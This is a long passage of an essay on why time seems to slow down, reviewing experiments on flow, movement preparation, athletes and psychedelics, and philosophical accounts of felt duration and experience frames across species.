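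Athletes and drug users report slowed time without needing to believe that they are about to die, so mortal fear can't be the only thing that slows time. Their reports also help test explanations of how fear slows it. If slowed time always comes from faster thinking, they should be thinking faster too. If it always comes from unusually rich memories, they should remember more. These states are also easier to study than life-threatening falls, because volunteers in a laboratory can do hundreds of trials.

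### Flow and the 50-second interval

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for full absorption in a task that demands about as much skill as a person has. A pianist is more likely to enter flow when playing a piece at the edge of her ability than when playing scales, which let her mind wander, or a piece far beyond her. People usually say that time passed quickly during flow.

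Lemmens, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Time flies when you're having flow*, measured this during the activity. Seventy young adults played Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music, at an easy, a medium and a hard level. As they played, they called out when they thought 50 seconds had passed. If 50 real seconds feel like 40, a player will tend to call out late. Players reported the most flow at the medium level, where 50-second intervals also seemed shorter than at the other two levels.

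The players' heart rates rose with each step in difficulty. If bodily arousal alone set the speed of an internal clock, the intervals should also have seemed longer with each step, from easy to medium to hard. The attentional gate fits the result better, since absorbed players have little attention left for counting pulses. The experiment may have understated the effect, because someone who has to keep track of 50 seconds can't be fully absorbed in a game.

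Athletes tend to report slow motion when they are "in the zone", which sounds much like flow. These reports are compatible with reports that time passes quickly in flow, because the two usually concern different lengths of time. If a tennis player hits 400 shots in a two-hour match, and the half-second before each shot seems to last twice as long as usual, the match seems just over three minutes longer. If absorption also makes the player miss a tenth of the internal clock's pulses over the two hours, the match seems 12 minutes shorter. The player could then truthfully report both that the ball seemed to slow down and that the match seemed to pass quickly.

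The two reports also describe different things. "The match flew by" is a passage-of-time judgement, while "the ball hung in the air" describes how an event looked. Duration estimates can differ from both. *The mind's clock in sport* describes a study of climbers crossing a high rope bridge. Climbers who were more aroused were quicker to think a minute had passed and felt time go faster, yet afterwards they thought the crossing had taken longer.

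Williams's remark is harder to explain in this way, because it covers a whole race. Hard exercise does affect timing. The same review describes people who cycled or rowed as hard as they could and judged that an interval had ended when 10 to 30% of it remained. At the top of that range, ten seconds would seem like about 14, far short of 60.

### Getting ready to hit the ball

Ball players often say that the ball slows down just before they hit it. Hagura, Kanai and colleagues suspected that getting ready to move causes this, and tested the idea in five experiments with 56 people in total (*Ready steady slow*, 2012).

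In the first experiment, 12 people held down a key and watched a white disc for 0.7 to 1.6 seconds. A sign on the disc showed whether they should touch the screen as soon as the disc turned hollow or stay put. They judged whether the disc had lasted a short or a long time. When they were preparing to reach, the disc could be shown for 85 milliseconds less and still seem to last as long as when they were staying put (p = 0.013), a stretch of about 7%.

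Preparing for a purely visual task did not have this effect. When nine people were preparing to identify a briefly flashed letter, they did not judge the disc to last any longer than when they could ignore the letter. How fully people could prepare also mattered. When a tilted line told them in advance whether to reach left or right, the disc seemed 68 milliseconds longer than when they knew only that they would have to reach. Hagura and colleagues argue that arousal can't explain this, because not knowing where to reach should, if anything, be more arousing.

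Arousal may still play a part. *Temporal distortion for angry faces* found that people preparing to push or pull a lever also judged faces to last longer. Angry faces normally seem to last longer than neutral ones, but the difference shrank when people were preparing to act. The researchers suggest that preparation had already raised arousal, so the angry expression added less to it.

The basic effect seems reliable. Binetti, Mancinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual lengthening of visual time throughout learning of hand-reaching actions*, had people judge durations of around a second while they waited to move a hand to a target. The durations seemed longer when people already knew where the target was, and on trials where they then started moving sooner. As practice made people start sooner, they also judged the durations as longer. But the smallest difference in duration they could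 detect stayed about the same, so preparation made the interval seem longer without making people better at timing it.

These are all duration judgements, and someone can overestimate a duration without seeing anything in slow motion. Hagura's fourth experiment is more relevant, because it tested how fast events *looked*. Twelve people watched a patch of light flicker and judged whether the flicker was slow or fast. When they were preparing to reach, the light had to flicker 0.14 more times per second to seem as fast as it otherwise did (p = 0.039). Attention can't easily explain this result, because it normally makes flicker look faster.

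Events therefore appeared to slow down before a movement, but by less than 2%, since the patch flickered 7 or 8 times a second on average. If preparation worked like slowing a film, the 7% increase in perceived duration should have come with a drop in perceived flicker rate of about half a flicker a second, nearly four times what Hagura and colleagues found. They acknowledge the mismatch and say that people judge duration and rate in different ways. That may be true, but it weakens the claim that a single slowing of visual experience explains both results.

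### Letters flashed before a movement

Hagura and colleagues also tested whether people take in rapid events better when they are about to move. Eleven people watched a stream of 24 letters, each shown for about 35 milliseconds, and reported whether it had contained a C or a G. In the last 300 milliseconds before the signal to reach, their accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher than when they were staying put (p = 0.014). The gain is substantial because guessing would give 50% and the experimenters had set the background brightness so that people averaged only 62% in practice.

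This appears to contradict the free-fall experiment, in which Stetson and colleagues found no improvement. But people falling backwards into a net have no skilled movement to prepare, unlike a driver about to swerve, and that difference could matter. Still, preparing an action can't be necessary for slow motion in accidents, because some survivors report it even though they could do nothing.

The letter results also warrant caution. Accuracy rose during the stream when people were preparing to reach, but it fell just as steeply when they were staying put, so part of the gap may reflect boredom in people who had nothing to do next. The paper also describes the final 300 milliseconds as the stretch where the two curves diverged. If the researchers chose that window after seeing the data, the difference will look larger and more certain than it is. Finally, the letters were hard to make out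 partly because of the lighting, so people may have become better at seeing faint contrasts rather than brief events.

The Royal Society's *Ready Steady Slow* (2012), a press summary, presents the study as confirmation of what ball players say. But the volunteers touched a screen rather than hitting a ball. If the 7% stretch carried over to a ball in flight for half a second, the flight would seem about 35 milliseconds longer. A player might find that useful without noticing it as slow motion.

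### What studies of athletes have found

*The mind's clock in sport* reviews 32 experimental studies of athletes' timing. It concludes that the idea that elite team players experience slow motion "lacks empirical confirmation". The studies also did not confirm that athletes gain temporal resolution in moments of high risk, though the reviewers think this may be because such moments are so hard to study.

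The main pattern in the review is that people overestimate intervals of less than a second and underestimate longer ones. The reviewers suggest that this helps athletes by making brief moments of decision feel longer and long periods of effort feel shorter. However, people who don't play sport show the same pattern. In one study, experienced fencers and non-athletes both reproduced intervals of less than a second as too long, but the fencers' errors were smaller. If stretching brief moments gave fencers an advantage, we would expect them to do it more than non-athletes. The pattern may simply arise because people's answers tend to drift towards the middle of the range when they reproduce a mixture of short and long durations.

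Goalkeepers provide the best evidence of finer timing in athletes. When a single flash comes with two beeps close together, people often see two flashes. Professional football goalkeepers experienced this illusion over a narrower range of gaps between flash and beep than outfield players or non-athletes did, so they were better at separating sights from sounds. But they have this ability in a quiet laboratory as well as in a match. A lasting advantage should come to feel normal, as it should for the person whose thinking doubled in speed long ago, so it doesn't explain why one particular shot looks slow.

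Anticipation could explain more. When a moving object suddenly vanishes, people tend to remember it as slightly farther along its path than it was. A meta-analysis in the review found that this forward shift is larger in experts than in novices (a standardised difference of 0.73, between medium and large). Four years of badminton training also increased it. Experienced players therefore seem to predict movement more strongly, which may let them choose a shot earlier, and the time left over could make the ball seem slow.

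This resembles Arstila's driver, who saw the approaching car cover less ground with each shift of attention. The tennis player would see the ball cover less ground before making a decision. An expert may need fewer mental steps to decide, so no single step has to run faster. Experts would find their usual speed normal, but on a good day they might decide sooner than even they expect. This idea fits a 2010 study, cited by Hagura and colleagues, in which balls that were easier to intercept also seemed slower. However, people may call a ball slow because they found it easy to intercept.

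### Reports and trials of psychedelics

Drug users describe much larger changes than any in the laboratory studies of movement. Taylor quotes Aldous Huxley, who wrote that psychedelics can "telescope aeons of blissful experience into one hour". One LSD user reported that hundredths of a second on a stopwatch passed like seconds, a hundredfold slowing that matches the figure Heim gave.

A screen that redraws 60 times a second cannot show every hundredth of a second. If the stopwatch was on such a screen, the user could not have seen each hundredth go by, however sharp their vision had become. They may have seen the display as slow, or imagined some of it.

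Three double-blind, placebo-controlled trials measured how psychedelics affect how people time intervals of a few seconds. *Effects of psilocybin on time perception and temporal control of behaviour* (Wittmann, Carter and colleagues, 2007) and *The effects of psilocybin on time perception in humans* (2026) used doses strong enough to alter consciousness. In *The effects of microdose LSD on time perception*, Yanakieva, Polychroni and colleagues (2018) gave older adults doses so small that people barely notice them.

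| Trial | Drug and dose | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittmann and colleagues, 12 people | Psilocybin, 115 or 250 µg per kg of body weight | Hear a tone of 1.5 to 5 s, then switch off a second tone after the same time | At the higher dose, tones of 4 to 5 s came out too short; shorter tones did not change |
| *The effects of psilocybin on time perception in humans*, 24 people | Psilocybin, 260 µg per kg | Judge whether a circle lasted closer to 1 s or 3 s | Circles lasting 2.5 or 3 s seemed shorter |
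| Yanakieva and colleagues, 48 people | LSD, 5, 10 or 20 µg in total | See a circle for 0.8 to 4 s, then hold a key for the same time | For circles of 2 s or more, people held the key longer than on placebo |

A faster or slower internal clock doesn't easily explain the short reproductions in the 2007 trial. The same clock timed both tones, so any change in its speed would cancel out.

The volunteers may instead have lost part of the duration while holding it in mind. In *Effects of varied doses of psilocybin on time interval reproduction*, Wackermann, Wittmann and colleagues (2008) model memory for durations as two leaking water clocks. The first fills while the person hears the original tone, then leaks during the pause. The second fills during the reproduction, and the person stops when the levels match. If a tenth of the water in the first clock leaks away before the reproduction starts,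 the person will reproduce a five-second tone as about four and a half seconds. Wackermann and colleagues found a higher leak rate on psilocybin in both experiments.

In the 2026 trial, people needed to see the circle for longer before calling it long. The paper describes this as a sign that subjective time had slowed down, which is misleading. If a slower internal clock caused the shift, fewer pulses would accumulate while the circle was shown, and it would seem to have lasted less time. A person whose thinking had also slowed would see the world speed up, as Goody's patient saw the ward clock run fast. For the world to appear in slow motion, the person's internal processes would have to speed up instead.

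Yet the same volunteers said that time had passed much more slowly than usual on psilocybin. Their ratings of this slowing were almost unrelated to their timing of the circles (r = 0.11). This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because they rated the whole session but timed the circles 260 minutes after taking the drug, when the effects were wearing off. Still, the trial provides no evidence that people who feel time slowing on psilocybin also judge durations to be longer.

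The low-dose LSD trial had roughly the opposite outcome. The volunteers held the key down longer but reported no clear changes in perception or thinking, so the drug seems to have affected their timing without making them feel that time had slowed. The longer presses may reflect slightly more accurate answers rather than stretched time, because people on placebo tended to let go too early after circles shown for longer, and people on LSD did so less. The effect was strongest at 10 µg, not at 20 µg, and each group had only 12 people.

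Older experiments found a similar mismatch between how people said time felt and how they judged its length. *Subjective time under altered states of consciousness in ayahuasca users* describes a study in which LSD and mescaline did not affect how well people identified intervals of 0.3 to 1 second, although all of them said they had lost their sense of time. Yanakieva and colleagues also cite work in which people on LSD, at 1 to 2 µg per kg, tended to underestimate periods of 15 minutes to four hours, although people who felt minutes as hours might be expected to overestimate them. The early LSD experiments were small or poorly controlled, so they are weak evidence.

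### Whether psychedelics speed up vision or thought

If psychedelics made the world seem slower by sharpening temporal resolution, people on them should be better at following rapid changes. I know of no trial that has both measured felt slowing and included a flicker test, but related evidence suggests the opposite.

 

In *Cross-Species Evidence for Psilocin-Induced Visual Distortions*, 15 people judged whether pictures were still or moving. They were right 98.7% of the time on placebo but only 76.0% of the time on psilocybin, mostly because still pictures, especially faces, seemed to move. Another six could not do the task at the height of the drug's effect. This task differs from separating two flashes, but a visual system that was simply taking in more pictures per second should not have made these mistakes.

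Psilocybin also slows people's responses. *Acute effects of psilocybin on attention and executive functioning*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found a large increase in reaction times (a standardised difference of 1.13) and no reliable change in accuracy. In *The influence of psilocybin on subconscious and conscious emotional learning*, people took an average of 1.73 seconds per trial on the drug, 29% longer than the 1.34 seconds they took on placebo.

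Phillips could reply that slow answers don't prove slow thinking. A person on psilocybin may have many thoughts unrelated to the task, and in his theory those thoughts count too. The reply is reasonable, since someone distracted by visual distortions will be slow to press a button.

The tapping tests by Wittmann and colleagues are harder to explain by faster thinking. The researchers asked people to tap a key at whatever pace felt neither too fast nor too slow. At the high dose of psilocybin, the gap between taps grew from 692 to 949 milliseconds. If people choose a comfortable pace by how much thinking fits between taps, faster thinking should have shortened the gap. Clumsiness doesn't seem to be the reason they slowed down, because psilocybin had no clear effect on their maximum tapping speed. The result doesn't support the faster-thought account, but it isn't decisive, because people may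 just have been relaxed or dazed.

### Cannabis and stimulants

People who have taken THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, tend to overestimate intervals and to stop too early when asked to produce one. One would expect both effects if their internal clock ran faster.

A faster internal clock doesn't necessarily bring faster thinking. THC seems to lengthen estimates of duration, but cannabis generally slows reactions and impairs short-term memory. The clicks in the Manchester experiments also lengthened estimates, but they sped up simple mental work.

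Stimulants such as amphetamine and cocaine are better candidates for a drug that produces all of these effects at once. They raise the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation. Wittmann and colleagues cite animal studies in which drugs that boost dopamine appear to speed up the internal clock and drugs that block dopamine appear to slow the clock down. Hagura and colleagues note that a dopamine-boosting drug helped healthy volunteers recognise words shown very briefly, and that people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, tend to experience time as contracted. They suggest that dopamine may also cause the effects of preparing to move.

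The drug research comes closest here to linking longer durations with quicker perception, but the evidence comes from separate experiments, some on animals. Recognising a brief word also depends on attention and reading, so it doesn't show that people could separate flashes that would normally blur together. To establish the connection, researchers would have to give one group of people a stimulant, measure their duration estimates, flicker thresholds and speed of thought together, and ask whether events looked slow.

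Stimulants are also a good way to test Arstila's claim that coffee acts too gradually to slow the world down. Smoked or injected cocaine reaches the brain within seconds. If it speeds up thinking that suddenly, the world should appear to slow down, at least until the user adjusts. Taylor lists psychedelics but not stimulants among the main triggers of slow motion, though this may only be because the request for accounts mentioned psychedelics by name.

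### Explanations that survive without danger

Fear-based explanations can cover only some of these cases. Arstila's version can be extended to sport, because norepinephrine also responds to important events that aren't frightening, and an athlete about to receive a serve is highly alert. It is less plausible for someone who has been lying down for two hours on psilocybin, because their expectations have had longer to adjust than those of the free-fall volunteers, which had supposedly adjusted already.

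The memory account also fits these cases poorly. People on a drug can notice time dragging as it happens, whereas a climber can describe a fall only afterwards. Hagura's volunteers judged the flicker within moments of seeing it, which left little time for rich memories to distort their judgement. Wittmann and colleagues had people on psilocybin watch boxes light up and repeat the order. The more this memory span declined, the more people reported an altered sense of time (r = −0.69) and feelings of depersonalization (r = −0.83). This was short-term memory, so the finding doesn't rule out vivid recollections later, but the memory account gives no reason to expect worse memory to accompany an altered sense of time.

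Noyes also classed the experiences of accident survivors as depersonalization. But the correlations linking depersonalization to slowed time come from only 12 people, each counted at two doses, and they don't show which change caused the other. Taylor goes further than Noyes and argues that the normal sense of self creates our experience of time, and that accidents, sport, meditation and drugs all slow time by disrupting that sense of self. This theory covers all the cases, but it doesn't explain why a disrupted self should make time slow down, when around one in five police officers found that it sped up.

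The evidence from sport best supports the idea that the experience of slow motion depends on a person's speed *relative* to the world. A player who anticipates well gets more done before the ball arrives, and experiments on movement found small changes in the direction the idea predicts. On psychedelics, the mental processes that can be measured mostly slow down, so the idea holds only if thoughts that weren't measured become more frequent. Athletes and LSD users may be using the same words for different experiences. The athlete has time to spare, while the drug user may have lost track of how long a few seconds usually feel.

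## Whether experience has a speed of its own

An athlete who sees the ball hang in the air and a drug user for whom a minute drags are both comparing the moment with how time usually goes for them. We cannot use that comparison to tell whether one mind's usual pace is faster than another's. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that time presumably seems neither fast nor slow to a hummingbird on a normal day. If the bird's experience nevertheless runs faster than ours, the difference must be something other than a feeling of slowness.

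### Quickly and Slowly

To make the question precise, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee imagined two people called Quickly and Slowly in his unpublished draft *Subjective Duration* (2013). A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly, and the same ratio holds for every other duration they can perceive. The names describe how fast the world seems to move to each of them, so we would call Slowly's mind the faster one.

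Suppose Slowly and Quickly both watch a glass fall from a high shelf for half a second. Slowly experiences the fall the way Quickly would experience a one-second fall. Yet both correctly say that it took half a second, because each has learned from clocks what half a second is like. The glass doesn't seem slow to Slowly either, since glasses have always fallen that way for Slowly. This differs from an overestimate, in which someone gets the duration wrong.

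Lee thinks such a pair is possible and asks what the difference between them would be. He returned to the problem in a handbook chapter, which Phillips summarises in *The significance of temporal experience* (2017). If all of someone's brain processes sped up by the same factor, most of us would expect events to look to that person the way slower events look to us. It is hard to explain how two people can differ in this way when neither is under an illusion.

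Mogensen suggests applying the human evidence to the problem by finding out what changes in people when time seems to slow down, then asking whether the normal level of whatever changes differs between kinds of mind. If faster thinking makes a fall look slow to a climber, a creature that always thinks that fast could be a real-life Slowly. But the climber's experience includes a contrast with ordinary life that the creature's lacks, and the human reports can't show what, if anything, is left of felt slowing without that contrast.

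### Felt length as part of an experience

One appealing view, which Lee calls the phenomenal metric view, is that every stretch of experience has a felt length as well as a length by the clock. On this view, felt length is part of what an experience is like. It belongs to whole stretches and is a quantity, so one stretch can have twice the felt length of another.

Experience would then literally have a speed, equal to felt length divided by clock time. If a second holds one unit of felt length for Quickly and two for Slowly, Slowly's experience runs twice as fast as Quickly's. Lee attributes this view, or something close to it, to the philosopher Barry Dainton, citing his entry on temporal consciousness in an online encyclopedia of philosophy.

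The view that felt length is separate from clock time has an advantage over the simpler idea that an experience takes as long as the event in it seems to take. In an experiment that Phillips describes, a red circle shown for 800 milliseconds seemed to last as long as the black circles in the same series, which each lasted 1,050. If the experience of the red circle really took 1,050 milliseconds, the viewer would be a quarter of a second behind the world when it ended, and ten seconds behind after 40 such circles. Lee raised this problem in earlier work. If felt length is separate from clock time, the experience can take 800 milliseconds and still feel as long as the experience of a black circle, so the viewer never falls behind.

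Phillips, who defends the simpler idea, offers another explanation. The experiences of the black circles may have been briefer than the circles' time on screen, in which case the experience of the red circle need not have lasted longer than the red circle did.

### What stretches in the oddball effect

The red circle is an example of the oddball effect, in which an unusual item in a repetitive series seems to last longer than the others. Lee uses the effect to argue against the phenomenal metric view. If a stream of experience has a single felt length, stretching that length should stretch everything experienced at that moment, sounds as well as sights.

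Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) tested this in *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*. They compared it to slow-motion footage of a police car flying off a ramp, in which the car stays in the air longer, its siren drops in pitch and its lights blink more slowly. They first showed six people a photograph nine times, for half a second each, with a different photograph somewhere in the series. The odd one seemed to last 12% longer, so it needed only about 446 milliseconds on screen to match the others.

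They then played a beep with each picture, at 391 vibrations a second for the ordinary pictures and between 376 and 407 for the odd one. Six people had no difficulty judging whether the odd picture's beep was higher or lower than the rest. A 12% slowing would have made even the highest test beep sound like 363 vibrations a second, so they would have answered "lower" every time. In another test the pictures flickered, the ordinary ones at 10 flashes a second. A 12% slowing would have made 10 flashes a second look like 9, but people again judged the odd picture's rate correctly.

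Lee's draft describes the odd item as a sound, but it was a picture. The pitch result is also weaker evidence than it looks. People don't hear the 391 vibrations individually, so a stretched experience of the note G might just be a longer experience of G. Pariyadath and Eagleman acknowledge that the result may seem obvious, because the inner ear fixes pitch before the brain times anything. A more relevant test is whether the beep seems to last longer when the odd picture appears, and they mention earlier work in which it did.

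The flicker result is harder to dismiss, because people can see ten flashes a second as separate. But the rates in the test ranged from about 6 to 25 flashes a second, and only six people took part, so the test could have missed a slowing as slight as the one Hagura and colleagues found before a movement.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether all of experience stretches together. *Perceived time is spatial frequency dependent* (Aaen-Stockdale, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2011) cites a finding that the oddball effect extends across the whole visual field, which fits a single stretch. It also cites evidence against a single stretch, that the effect passes unevenly between sight and hearing. *Distortions of Subjective Time Perception Within and Across Senses* (van Wassenhove, Buonomano and colleagues, 2008) reports that what people see can change how long a sound seems to last. So the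 senses influence each other's timing without all changing together. A defender of felt length could give each sense its own length, but then Slowly's experience would no longer have one speed, and Lee asks how many separately stretchable streams a mind would have.

Pariyadath and Eagleman think the odd picture may seem long only because the repeated pictures seem shorter, as the brain responds less and less to what it expects. The first picture in a repetitive series also seemed long, but not when every picture was different. The first number in the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 seemed long too, but not when the numbers were scrambled, so predictability seems to matter even when the shapes change.

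Fear made no difference. When the odd picture showed something like a shark, a spider or a pointed gun, 15 people overestimated its duration by about 10%, compared with 11% for neutral pictures. Unusual images also don't always seem to last longer. When Aaen-Stockdale and colleagues used patches of stripes, a coarse patch among fine ones seemed longer, but a fine patch among coarse ones seemed shorter. The effect is useful for testing whether distortions spread, but it is a poor model of how people experience a car crash.

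### Experiences that present a span of time at once

Lee's second argument concerns how experience is organised in time. When you hear a doorbell go "ding-dong", you hear one note after the other. Lee holds what he calls the atomic view, that a single experience presents both notes *as* successive. He rejects the natural assumption that this experience has an earlier part for "ding" and a later part for "dong". Similarly, a diary page can list breakfast before lunch, although the whole page is there at once.

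*Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), the published version of this argument, is based on how the brain represents time. Signals from the eye or ear arrive over time. To detect movement or measure an interval, the brain has to combine earlier and later signals into one result, such as "moving left" or "half a second". Lee thinks that experience depends on this result, not on the drawn-out process that produces it.

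If Lee is right, we feel duration only within individual brief experiences. A longer stretch is a series of these experiences, and the series has no additional felt length. The brain can also revise the order in which we experience events. You may experience a flash as coming before a beep, and a moment later as coming after it, so events need not have a single order "in experience".

On this view, Quickly and Slowly can still differ. A half-second tone may feel different to each of them within a single experience. But the difference is no longer that one stream of experience flows faster than the other.

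Many philosophers of time reject the atomic view. Phillips's overview includes several who think that an experience of change must itself unfold over time. One of them, Carlos Montemayor, accepts that early stages of brain processing work as Lee describes but holds that those stages are not conscious. This is a fair challenge, because finding a summary of the last half-second somewhere in the brain doesn't show that the experience depends on that summary. On the other side, *Experience and Time* gives a different reason to doubt that our most basic experiences extend through time. If they did, what you experience now would depend on what happens next, which seems implausible. Lee's argument therefore depends on one side of an unresolved dispute.

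### Information as a way of keeping time

Someone who accepts the atomic view might still hope to measure felt length by the amount of experience in each second. Slowly might take in more detail per second than Quickly, or have more thoughts. The free-fall experiment was based on a similar idea, since it looked for slowed time by testing whether people's temporal resolution became sharper.

Lee answers that a mind can use information to measure time even if the felt length of time doesn't consist of information. An hourglass measures an hour by the amount of sand that falls, but an hour isn't made of sand. In the same way, the brain might estimate how long a scene lasted from how much information it had to process.

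Experiments with flicker fit this reading. In *How Long Depends on How Fast*, Herbst, Javadi and colleagues (2013) showed people displays that flickered at 4 to 166 flashes a second, and found that a display seems to last longer when people can perceive the flicker. *Toward understanding the role of visual hierarchy in flicker-induced time dilation*, a preregistered study, found the same effect in 19 people. People apparently treat visible change as a sign that time has passed, but these results don't show whether a display with more changes feels longer or only leads people to guess a longer time.

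Lee gives everyday counterexamples to the stronger claim. If you close your eyes, much less information reaches you, but the radio doesn't seem to speed up. Taking off your glasses doesn't make the world seem faster either. Hearing separates events much more finely than sight does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing than in sight. Arstila's appeal to gradual adaptation wouldn't explain the case of closed eyes, because closing them takes only an instant.

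These examples work against any theory in which felt length depends on the amount of detail in perception. They work less well against Phillips's relative view, since people keep thinking with their eyes shut. Lee replies that thoughts can affect how long something feels only if some mechanism keeps track of them. Without one, a mind could have a rush of thoughts and no sense of time.

That reply works only if felt length must involve some awareness of duration. Someone who believes in intrinsic felt length could say instead that a stretch of experience can be long without seeming long to anyone, but then it is no longer clear what "felt" means.

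### Felt duration in retrospect

Lee concludes that a stretch of experience has felt duration only in the sense that it seems, looking back, to have lasted a certain time. People can look back before the experience is over, as when someone twenty minutes into a dull lecture already has an impression of how long it has been going on. Felt duration would then be like how surprising a story is, which depends on the story's effect on a reader and not just on its words.

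Lee's view differs from the memory account, although both give a large role to hindsight. According to the memory account, survivors are wrong about how slow the fall seemed as it happened, whereas Lee thinks the fall as a whole had no felt length for them to be wrong about. He can still allow that the rock face really seemed to go by slowly at each moment, because a single brief experience can present slow movement.

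Lee admits that the view has drawbacks. Impressions of duration change, so the same event can have several felt durations. James's week of travel felt short as it passed and long in memory, and on Lee's view neither is the true felt duration. Someone too confused to form any impression of duration would have had an experience with no felt duration.

Lee holds that experience over time is nothing more than its moments, and that we do not feel clock time itself. This view has its oddest consequence for experiences that do not change. If one steady hum lasts five minutes and an otherwise identical one lasts fifteen, each moment of the short hum can be paired with the moment three times as far into the long one, so that minute two goes with minute six. The hums sound exactly alike within every pair. It follows from Lee's view that hearing the long hum is no different in itself from hearing the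 short one, apart from the hearer's growing sense of how long it has gone on. Lee's own example is pain, which makes the conclusion even harder to accept.

One could object that a longer experience contains more experience. The fifteen-minute hum would then involve three times as much hearing, whatever the hearer thought about it afterwards. That seems sensible, but it measures experience only by clock time, so it gives no reason to say that Slowly has more experience in a minute than Quickly does.

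### Twice as fast by what measure

To say that one mind's experience runs *twice* as fast as another's, we need something we can count or measure in both. Lee (2017), in *Explaining away temporal flow*, raises this problem for the philosopher Simon Prosser, who thinks how a duration feels depends on the role it plays for the perceiver. Events seem quick, for example, if they are hard to follow and respond to. On this view, someone whose brain ran uniformly faster than ours would see the world in slow motion. Prosser expresses the difference in "A-seconds", a subjective unit of time whose length in clock seconds varies from mind to mind.

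Lee agrees that a brain's internal workings determine how durations feel, but he doesn't see where the A-seconds come from. A half-second pause and a one-second pause may put the brain into different states, just as tasting a lemon and tasting an orange do. But that difference does not by itself make one pause feel twice as long as the other, just as nothing about the taste of an orange makes it twice the taste of a lemon.

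Phillips's relative view seems to avoid the problem by taking a ratio between outside events and activity in the mind, but a brain does many things at once, and their speeds can differ. If one person shifts attention twice as fast as another but takes just as long to recall a name, it is unclear whether that person's experience is twice as fast, equally fast or something in between. Lee and Prosser both find it very hard to say which internal process should serve as the standard. Mogensen adds that thinking has no natural unit. Comparing the amounts of thought in two very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

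Lee's imaginary pair makes this difficulty easy to miss. If every process in Slowly's brain runs at exactly twice the speed of its counterpart in Quickly's, every possible standard gives the same answer, and we don't have to choose one. When we compare a person with a bird, the standards will probably give different answers.

Lee is inclined to think that how a duration feels is a quality of experience that does not consist in representing a particular length of time. If so, Quickly and Slowly may differ as two people would if tomatoes looked to one the way limes look to the other. Their experiences would really differ, but not obviously in speed.

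### Experience in frames

If experience came in frames, we could count them. In 1864 the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that experience is a succession of separate moments, and that the rate at which they follow one another is our basic measure of time. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme developed the idea in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (2014). She calls each frame a quantum, which feels like a single unit of duration. In her theory, the felt duration of a long event is the approximate number of quanta it fills, and that of a very short event is the share of a quantum it seems to take up.

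Suppose a person has 10 frames a second and a bird has 25. A two-second gust of wind fills 20 frames for the person and 50 for the bird, so it feels as long to the bird as a five-second gust would to the person. A 50-millisecond click fills half a frame for the person and one and a quarter frames for the bird. In both cases the felt duration is two and a half times as long for the bird, which is the fixed ratio that Prosser's theory lacked.

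The calculation assumes that a frame feels equally long to the bird and the person. But the bird's frames last 40 milliseconds and the person's last 100, and perhaps a shorter frame feels shorter. More frames would then make experience smoother without making it longer, as with television pictures. Mogensen suggests that a defender could treat a frame as the basic unit by definition, much as a standard bar once defined the metre. But people can compare lengths by carrying a metre bar from place to place, and they have no similar way to compare how long a frame feels to a bird and to a person.

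There is some evidence that human experience comes in frames. In films, wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards. If a wheel has eight spokes, 45 degrees apart, and turns 40 degrees between one picture and the next, each spoke stops 5 degrees short of where the next spoke was, so the wheel seems to have turned back 5 degrees. Mogensen cites experiments in which people saw the same illusion directly, in steady light, which suggests that people also see in separate samples.

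He also describes a 2020 study by Michael Herzog and colleagues in which people watched a stream of vertical lines that contained small sideways shifts. Two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two cancelled but the third stayed separate, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. A smoothly sliding window would have combined the last two as well. Fixed windows, each closing before the next opens, explain the result better.

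Other researchers connect frames with the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity in the brain that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. People with slower alpha rhythms are worse at telling rapid events apart. In a 2020 experiment, Giovanna Mioni and colleagues used weak electric currents to speed the rhythm up or slow it down, and people's judgements of duration rose or fell accordingly. This is the result that best fits von Baer's proposal, but an internal clock that took its pulses from the alpha rhythm would also produce it, whether or not experience came in frames.

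The two lines of evidence also imply different frame lengths. A fall of two and a half seconds would contain five or six of Herzog's windows, but 20 to 30 alpha cycles. Peter White reviewed the evidence for frames in 2018 and found it unpersuasive. Even if the brain updates experience in steps, experience could continue without a break between updates, as the picture on a screen does. And if some minds are continuous, they have no frames to count, and the theory can't be used to measure how fast they run.

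Merino-Rajme suggests that a person aware of more frames would notice that more time had passed. Mogensen doubts that people are aware of frames at all, and thinks they could notice a change of rate by seeing finer detail. But people in the free-fall experiment showed no sign of seeing finer detail, so he concludes that slowed time in accidents needs a different explanation from slowed time that comes with sharper vision.

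Merino-Rajme's later paper *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* (2022) complicates the idea of a single speed. She asks why a train journey seems short to someone absorbed in music. The attentional gate explains this poorly, because following music requires attention to time. She proposes that absorption splits felt time, so that time seems to pass only in a side branch for the music. When the listener returns to the journey, less time seems to have passed there. The music and the journey would then have different felt durations for the same person, even if both took twenty minutes.

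### Flicker thresholds in animals

The fastest flicker that can be seen varies far more between animal species than between people. The table's figures for people, the pied flycatcher (a small songbird) and insects come from Mogensen. The last column shows what follows if the flicker threshold measures the speed of experience.

| Animal | Flicker threshold (flashes a second) | What an hour would amount to in human terms |
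|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 15 minutes |
| Human | about 60 | 1 hour |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 | 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |

The human figures alone give reason to doubt that the threshold measures the speed of experience. Some of the young adults Haarlem and colleagues tested had thresholds nearly twice as high as others. If the threshold measured the speed of experience, those with the higher thresholds would experience nearly twice as much time as the others, yet two people with such different thresholds can presumably hold a conversation without either finding the other slow. The slanted beam also lowered the thresholds of Muth and colleagues' divers, but nobody would conclude from this that time passed faster for them during the test.

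The threshold also cannot be a count of frames, at least if frames are as long as the evidence for them suggests. Some people can see a light flicker at 50 flashes a second, even though five flashes fall within a single alpha cycle and more than 20 within one of Herzog's windows. If everything inside a frame blurred together, the light would look steady at a far lower rate.

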